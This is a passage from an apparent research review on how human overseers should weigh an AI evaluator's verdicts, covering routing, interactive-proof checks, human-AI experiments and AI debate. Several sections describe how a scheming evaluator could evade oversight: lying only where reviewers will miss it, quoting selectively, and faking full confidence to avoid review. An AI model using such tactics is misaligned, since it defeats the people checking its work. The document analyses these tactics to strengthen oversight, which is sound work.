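For example, suppose two judges assess 100 changes. Each has 80% confidence in every "safe" verdict and 60% confidence in every "faulty" verdict.

- Both say "safe" about 40 changes, and all 40 are safe.
- Both say "faulty" about another 40, and 20 of them are faulty.
- They disagree about the last 20, with each judge saying "safe" about ten. All 20 are faulty.

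In one example, two judges review the same 100 changes. Each says "safe" 50 times with 80% confidence and is right 40 times, and says "faulty" 50 times with 60% confidence and is right 30 times. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and each judges 70 changes correctly. They disagree on 20 changes, and following the more confident judge gives the wrong answer on all of them, so this rule gets only 60 changes right. Averaging their probabilities does equally badly. Both rules fail because a judge who says "safe" is right 80% of the time overall, but never when the other judge says "faulty".

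Peng and colleagues conclude that combining judges also requires either independent errors or data on how the judges' errors occur together. Their exception for certainty supports a simple arrangement in which the evaluator decides and the engineer overrides only obvious mistakes. This fits Raz's exception for clear mistakes, but the guarantee holds only if the engineer is right every time they claim certainty, not just 95% of the time.

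A branch of machine learning called learning to defer uses data on both the model and the person. Here "defer" has nearly the opposite meaning, because the model hands cases to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed it from rejection learning, an older method in which a model declines to decide cases when it isn't confident enough. They showed that rejection learning amounts to assuming that the person is equally reliable on every case. In one of their examples, a model is very inaccurate at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

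Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact condition when every error costs the same. The model should hand over a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer:

max P(Y = y | X = x) ≤ P(Y = M | X = x)

Y is the true answer, M is the person's answer and X is the information available to the model. The person may know things not included in X, but the model only needs to estimate how often the person is right in cases with a similar X.

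Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 changes involve an unusual storage system. The evaluator is right about 66% of those and 96% of the rest, which gives its usual 90% overall. The engineer has worked with that system for years and is right about 83% of those changes and 73% of the rest, or 75% overall. Sending the 200 changes to the engineer raises overall accuracy to 93.4%. But if these changes were hard for everyone and the engineer was right about only 60% of them, sending them to the engineer would reduce overall accuracy to 88.8%. The evaluator's confidence would be equally low either way. Routing helps only if the hospital can identify in advance a group of cases on which the person does better.

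The hospital can apply this condition to a finished model by comparing the two records on each kind of change. A developer who can still train the model may do better. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can separate right answers from wrong ones only with a straight line. It will probably do badly on two groups of cases if it is trained on both at once. If an expert judges the larger group perfectly, the developer can leave that group to the expert and train the model to do well on the smaller one. Training the model separately and comparing confidence afterwards misses this division. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), later researchers extended the 2020 method to several experts, but the extensions can fail to find a perfect division even when the available models allow one.

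Overseers who can look at only part of a case must also choose which part to examine. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) found that rules which considered both how likely overseers were to disagree with the AI and how much each disagreement mattered to the outcome consistently did better than rules which considered only the likelihood of disagreement. For example, an engineer and an evaluator might disagree constantly about whether code is easy to read, but settling this would give them almost no information about whether the backup will restore.

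### When some errors cost more than others

All of these calculations count errors, but passing a faulty change usually does more harm than delaying a safe one. The engineer should approve a change only if the odds that it is safe are greater than the ratio of the two harms. In the 90/75 example, the limits are as follows:

| Verdicts | Chance that the change is safe | Approve if a fault is less than this many times as bad as a delay |
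|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 96.4% | 27 |
| Evaluator says safe, engineer not consulted | 90% | 9 |
| Evaluator says safe, engineer says faulty | 75% | 3 |
| Evaluator says faulty, engineer says safe | 25% | 1/3 |

If a fault is ten times as bad as a delay, a change should pass when both the evaluator and the engineer approve it, but not when only the evaluator does. Over 1,000 changes, the evaluator alone would pass 50 faulty changes and stop 50 safe ones, which is as bad as 550 delays. Requiring both approvals would pass about 12 faulty changes and stop about 162 safe ones, which is as bad as roughly 290 delays. The engineer's objection should therefore stop a change the evaluator has approved, even though the engineer is probably wrong. The advice never to reverse the evaluator still holds, because it was about what to believe.

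If a fault is a hundred times as bad as a delay, approval from both judges isn't enough either, and the hospital needs more evidence, such as a test restore. If the test exposes nine faults in ten and never rejects a safe change, passing it raises the odds that the change is safe from 27:1 to 270:1.

### Allowing for hostile intent

The evaluator is 90% accurate when it works honestly. Suppose that in a critical case it deliberately gives the wrong verdict with probability q, and is otherwise wrong 10% of the time. Its total chance of error is then q + 0.10 × (1 − q), or 0.10 + 0.90q. The engineer alone is wrong 25% of the time, so deferring to the evaluator is more accurate only if 0.10 + 0.90q < 0.25, or q < 1/6.

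A track record does little to show that q is below one sixth. If one change in 1,000 is critical and the evaluator lies about every one of them, its accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.9%. A test on 10,000 old changes couldn't reliably detect that difference, even if the evaluator behaved the same way in the test as in real work.

The limit on q is much lower if deliberate errors do more damage than honest ones. They could, because a hostile evaluator can choose the change that would destroy the most records, rather than erring wherever the code is confusing. If a deliberate error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, deferring is better only while 0.10 × (1 − q) + 10q is below 0.25, so q must be below about 1.5%. If it does a hundred times as much, q must be below about 0.15%. An overseer can therefore have good reason not to defer on the most dangerous decisions even if they think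 hostile intent is very unlikely.

Investigating disagreements also protects less well against a hostile evaluator than against an honest one. If the evaluator can predict which faults the engineer will miss, it can lie only about those. Its lies would then produce no disagreements for the engineer to investigate.

### Checking claims without seeing inside the model

An overseer can avoid estimating q by using checks that would expose a false claim whatever the AI's aims. Computer scientists study such checks in interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks for details and checks them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) apply this idea to a person reviewing a language model's claim, allowing for mistakes by both the person and the model. They call this verifiability without transparency because the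 person never sees inside the model or learns how it reached its answer.

In the main example, an organiser must decide whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement in advance, for instance that Lee's two talks don't overlap. In each round, they pick one requirement at random, ask the model for the relevant entries and compare these with the original records. They accept the schedule once enough checks pass, but reject it if any check fails or time runs out first.

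How much a passed check is worth depends on the probability d that a correctly performed check would expose a false claim, and the probability c that the overseer performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − cd. The overseer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by 1 − cd after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim.

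Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds. The person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. If the claim is true and the model is honest, the person accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed, where a is the chance that the model gives an adequate answer. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

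Suppose a fault would damage half the files in a backup, and the engineer performs 95% of test restores correctly. Each restore of a random file has a 47.5% chance of exposing the fault. A bad backup therefore has at most a 4% chance of passing five restores, while a good backup has at least a 77% chance. These limits hold even if the evaluator is scheming. But if the fault damages one file in 10,000, five random restores will almost certainly miss it. The engineer therefore needs to know how widely the damage would spread, and a hostile evaluator would have reason to pass faults that damage only a few important files.

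Several small checks can be better than one large check if each is much easier to do. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers: redoing the whole multiplication, or running five quick random tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests, so only the tests meet a 5% target. But Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets the target.

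Random checks work poorly when a single error could be anywhere in a long list. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, reducing the chance of a missed conflict to 5% takes more than 300 random checks, all passed. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice. That takes 200 checks and, if the organiser is equally reliable on both passes, misses a conflict at most 1% of the time.

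The guarantees come from the prescribed checks rather than the conversation itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without these checks or the acceptance threshold. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, one model accepted unchanged 32% of its partner's initially wrong answers but only 25% of the initially right ones.

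They haven't yet tested whether people can perform the prescribed checks reliably. The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. A claim about a backup can meet both requirements, but a decision about which patient gets the last hospital bed can't.

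## Experiments in which people get help from a more accurate AI

The calculations above show how much weight an overseer should give an AI's verdict, but not whether people actually give it that weight. Hundreds of experiments bear on this. The most useful ones measure how accurate people are alone, how accurate an AI is alone, and how accurate people are when they can see the AI's advice. Someone who used preemptive deference on every case would score exactly what the AI scores alone. People who see the advice and then make up their own minds are using some form of total-evidence weighing. Comparing their score with the AI's can therefore show which policy gives more right answers.

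### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The experiments therefore did not show, on average, what researchers call complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

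The combination of person and AI beat either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the advice, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

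Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. This fits the argument that a weaker judge cannot reliably spot a stronger judge's mistakes, although the experiments don't test that argument directly.

In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the average is weak evidence about arrangements like routing by confidence. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

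Later work has mostly confirmed these findings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that newer systems were solving the problem. The loss reappeared with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). However, only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

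In the new analysis, results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

The average may also be too pessimistic about people who have time to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session without getting this feedback. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no gain. None of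 the studies assigned feedback at random, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, the hospital's engineer is better placed than most participants, because the engineer eventually learns which backups restored.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing by confidence on a real oversight task at Google DeepMind, deciding whether a sentence written by a chatbot is accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

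The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as their AI evaluator. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, and was fairly well calibrated.

They also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate the sentences without AI help. Each sentence received five or six ratings on average. When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced its verdict with the raters' majority verdict.

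| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unassisted rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of unassisted raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences going to unassisted raters | 89.3% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences going to raters who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper puts the unassisted majority at 84.7%, which is still below the AI.

The gain from routing came from 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly (169), while the majority vote of unassisted raters was correct on 71.3% (200). Giving them to the raters therefore produced about 30 more correct answers, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

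The raters were worse fact-checkers than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on difficult sentences. The AI was right about 92% of the sentences on which it was confident, and its accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower on those it was unsure about. Mozannar and Sontag identified this as the condition for handing cases over, and the AI's confidence was good enough to find a group of cases that met it.

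Routing by confidence leaves many errors uncorrected. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 it kept, so an overseer who reviewed only the doubtful cases would miss more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. A range of other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

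### Evidence, reasons, verdicts and confidence

The raters were already more accurate than the AI on the 280 doubtful sentences, so it was unclear whether the AI could help them. To find out, Jain and colleagues divided a new round of raters into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One group read opposing arguments from the AI for "accurate" and "inaccurate", and did no better than the unassisted raters.

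Help significantly improved raters' accuracy only when it showed them the search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows the reason. The table converts the reported accuracies into the number of sentences an average rater would judge correctly.

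| What the rater saw | AI right (169 sentences) | AI wrong (111 sentences) | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 121 | 68 | 189 |
| Search results and quotations | 134 | 71 | 205 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 146 | 50 | 196 |

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they gave 25 more right answers where the AI was right, but 18 fewer where it was wrong. This drop of 18 is overreliance, which means following an AI's wrong advice when one's own judgment would have been right. Seeing only quotations helped raters less where the AI was right, but didn't reduce the number of right answers where it was wrong.

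A verdict shown with only a confidence score also caused overreliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but the drop could have been due to chance. The confidence score did surprisingly little to prevent overreliance, given that it was never above 62% on these sentences. Raters had also read warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Offering them a bonus of an hour's pay for accurate work didn't reduce overreliance on the reasoning and verdicts either.

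Showing raters only the quotations probably worked better because an AI can find the right web page and still misread it. Raters who don't see the AI's verdict and argument have to decide for themselves what a quotation shows, and may get it right where the AI got it wrong. The quotations were also more dependable than the rest of the AI's output, because software checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results.

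The hospital could try something similar when its evaluator has low confidence in a verdict. The engineer would see the lines that delete the old backup and any lines that test the new one, instead of "safe, 60%". They would then judge whether the test comes first.

### What practice changed

The last round had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran another in which more people rated each sentence using the search results and quotations. The majority was right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or 237, which is 68 more than the AI got right. This raises accuracy on the full set by 3.6 points, to 91.3%.

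Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice rather than the quotations. People from all the earlier rounds could take part in this one, so many of the raters had more practice than those who scored 89.3%.

Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. In a further round, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Accuracy was 90.3% when the doubtful sentences were routed to a majority vote of unassisted raters, and 90.5% when the raters saw the quotations. Routing still helped, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference.

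The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. These raters had become good enough that the AI's mistakes hurt their accuracy more than its right answers helped.

An organisation therefore can't test a form of assistance once and assume it will keep working. An evaluator's notes might help a newly hired engineer but mislead the same engineer a year later. The hospital could check whether the notes still help by having engineers review a random sample of changes without them and comparing the results with those of reviews that used the notes.

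### The same approach on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. Jain also led this project. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the items without help.

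The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to test them, which is a stricter test than Jain and colleagues had used. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four items. The study was much too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

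People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so a rule that sent exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

People were no more accurate than the AI on the items where it was least confident. In a test set of 122 such items, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, the majority vote of unassisted raters 35.2%, and individual raters 28.4%. Many questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On the fact-checking sentences, by contrast, people were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low.

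The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which of its answers were right. Even a well-calibrated AI can have this problem. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 transcripts, gets 77 right, and states 77% confidence in every verdict. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an overseer find the 23 wrong verdicts.

GPT-5-mini came close to this on the three sources about deception, where it was right about 77% of the time. Of the items tested, these most resemble checking an AI system for misconduct. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 100% for a perfect signal and 50% for a coin toss. On the deception items it was about 50% for all 39 ways of calculating confidence that they tried. Recalibration can't fix this, because rescaling the confidence scores doesn't help separate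 right answers from wrong ones.

Other signals might work better. One of the deception sources contains conversations in which a chatbot posing as a tutor tries to get the user to do something risky. People tended to catch social manipulation, such as fishing for someone's email address, while the AI tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. The majority of raters was right about 50 of the 60 test conversations, and the AI was right about 49. Sending each conversation to people or to the AI based on the type of threat could use both strengths. But Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results and have not tested it on new conversations.

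### Two likely answers or smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence items. In top-2 assistance, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, the AI split each item into about nine smaller questions and answered them. People then answered the questions on which the AI's confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and the AI combined everything into a final answer.

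The table shows how many of the 122 test items each method got right, using majority votes for the human answers.

| Type of item | Number | People alone | People with top-2 | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
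| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

The numbers in each row are small, and a difference of two or three items means little.

Top-2 assistance raised the accuracy of individual raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the benefit came from items the AI answered correctly, where raters improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it answered incorrectly, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

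Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues treat this as overreliance, but the 61% overstates the harm because most raters would have got those items wrong anyway. Comparing majority answers across all 191 low-confidence items gives a better idea of the harm. On 15 items, the majority answer was right among unassisted raters but not among raters who saw two wrong suggestions. On 24, a correct suggestion helped.

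Top-2 assistance also made majority voting less useful. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for unassisted raters, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for assisted raters. Assisted raters probably made the same mistakes because they saw the same suggestions.

Subtask delegation worked best on questions that require several separate facts, because people could look up each fact that the AI was unsure of. The result for long stories is less impressive than it looks, because the AI answered almost all of those subtasks itself.

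The method failed completely on deception because of how the AI divided the task. In one transcript, a chatbot gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI turned this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. People can't correct an error on a question they aren't asked, so an overseer who lets an evaluator decide what needs checking should write at least the main question themselves.

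### Preemption and weighing in practice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, most directly compare ways to handle disagreement. They reanalysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments from ten datasets, including dermatologists' skin cancer diagnoses. They compared showing people the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

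The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. With ordinary advice, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

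These figures allow an estimate of how well preemptive deference would have worked. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those.

| What happens when the person and the AI disagree | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person always keeps their own answer | 13 |
| The person sees the AI's answer and decides | 17 or 18 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 21 |
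| The person always adopts the AI's answer | 21 |

Participants who weighed the AI's advice against their own judgment did worse than they would have by always deferring. This counts against telling overseers to consider the AI's view and then use their judgment, if they have no better way to judge than these participants had. It doesn't refute total-evidence weighing as an account of what people should believe, because someone who could tell good advice from bad would get more than 21 right, and an ideal weigher would at least match the AI.

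The averages combine datasets with very different results. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so a human tiebreaker was little better than a coin toss, and always following the AI would have been far more accurate. The tiebreaker procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

People may fail to follow a more accurate AI because they trust themselves too much, rather than because they trust the AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's probability. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. They gave about the right weight to the AI's prediction but too much to their own impressions. If overseers generally make this mistake, showing them that an AI is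 accurate may help less than showing them how often they are wrong when they disagree with it.

The best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found was to accept the AI's answer when it was confident and send the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. This supports a mixed policy in which people defer preemptively when the AI is confident and judge for themselves when it is not. But people may add less as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly better than the AI alone.

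Most participants in these fact-checking studies, and all those in the studies by Jain and Xu, were members of the public rather than specialists. A storage engineer might know much better when to reject an evaluator's advice, but expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Contextual information did improve their performance, which supports Lange's advice to consider reasons that the AI probably hasn't considered.

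Researchers also can't tell from accuracy scores whether a rater who adopted the AI's verdict let it replace their own reasons or gave it more weight than those reasons. Every item in these experiments had an answer that researchers could score against, so the results don't extend to moral questions.

None of the AI assistants was trying to mislead the people it helped, which is a more serious gap for oversight. Xu and colleagues included transcripts of deceptive AI systems, but the model that assessed those transcripts had no hidden aim. A scheming assistant could defeat some of the methods that worked best here. It could choose genuine quotations that supported a false verdict and leave out the rest. It could also give the same false verdict in all 50 runs, which would put its confidence at 100% and mean that no person reviewed the case.

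The tiebreaker procedure is harder to exploit in this way, because a verdict stands only if a person reached it without seeing the AI's answer. A lie would succeed only if the first person or the tiebreaker independently made the same mistake. That would not have been rare in these datasets, since tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong.

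## Experiments in which models argue before a weaker judge

In the tiebreaker procedure, the second person never learns why the AI reached its answer. This protects them from misleading arguments but also keeps them from hearing any good reasons the AI had. Researchers have also tried handling disagreements by having AI models argue about the question before a judge who knows less than they do.

### Debate and consultancy

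Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Carro, Mester and colleagues used a typical version in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They assigned two copies of a model opposing answers to a question with two possible answers. The copies simultaneously wrote opening arguments of up to 100 words, then had two more rounds in which each could respond to the other. A judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. At the hospital, one model would argue that the backup program is safe, another would argue that it is faulty, and the engineer would be the judge.

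In consultancy, only one model argues for an answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. In most experiments, the researchers assign the model's side without regard to the truth, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge can rely only on the quality of the argument, and one who always deferred to the model would be right only half the time.

Debate is a middle course between deferring and deciding unaided. The two models give opposite verdicts, so the judge still has to decide, but gets help finding the evidence because each debater has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. Debate should help if it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If one model invents a safeguard in the backup program, its opponent can name the file where the safeguard is supposed to be, and the engineer only has to open that file. The opponent needs at least one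 reply to do this, which may partly explain why the one-turn arguments in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study didn't help raters.

### What the early experiments hid from the judge

Debate first did well in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. More skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges also couldn't see the text, and they became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

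Debate can easily help a judge who can't see the text, because the debaters can just quote the relevant passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random, but that is a low standard because such a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without help.

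Either kind of experiment could resemble the engineer's situation. A debater can help by pointing to the fault if it is in one of 10,000 files that nobody has time to read, but quoting the relevant lines doesn't help if the engineer has already read and misunderstood them.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues chose questions that most people know little about, rather than hiding a text from the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The judges were people recruited through Prolific, who weren't allowed to look anything up. They chose a statement and rated their confidence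 from 0 to 100, once before reading the arguments and once after.

The study includes 507 human judgments from five experiments, but the main comparison uses 172 of them. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Right after | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
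| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Average confidence before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised people's confidence more.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the people who read debates began below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Their final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. With 92 people, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

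In two of the other experiments, 232 more people read debates and answered alone before discussing the question with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The debates led 58 of them to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The gain in accuracy is smaller than the headline figure but much less likely to be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy, 65.3%, from weighted voting, in which more confident people's votes count for more. They simulated the votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculating how each group would have voted. The weighted vote was right in 33 groups before the debate and 47 after it (p = 0.028). An ordinary majority vote was right in 45 after the debate, so the weighting made a difference of only two groups. When people discussed a debate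 with each other, their accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The debaters may have helped more on these questions than they would on the hardest oversight tasks. The questions depend on obscure facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and one debater can state the fact that the judge lacks. No specialist checked the statements, so some answers that the researchers counted as true may be wrong.

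### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The larger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates. They were weaker than the debaters but were right far more often than the human judges.

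*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) better explains when a model gains from debate. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. No model was told to defend a false answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

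Judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves rather than summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
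|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

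In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions, and approving an incorrect solution is the more dangerous error in the hospital example. Replies after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

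The judges that gained from debate scored within three points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by adopting its verdict. This supports deferring to a critic that the overseer knows is honest and better at the task. Checking is worth the effort mainly because the overseer may not know whether the critic is honest or better at the task.

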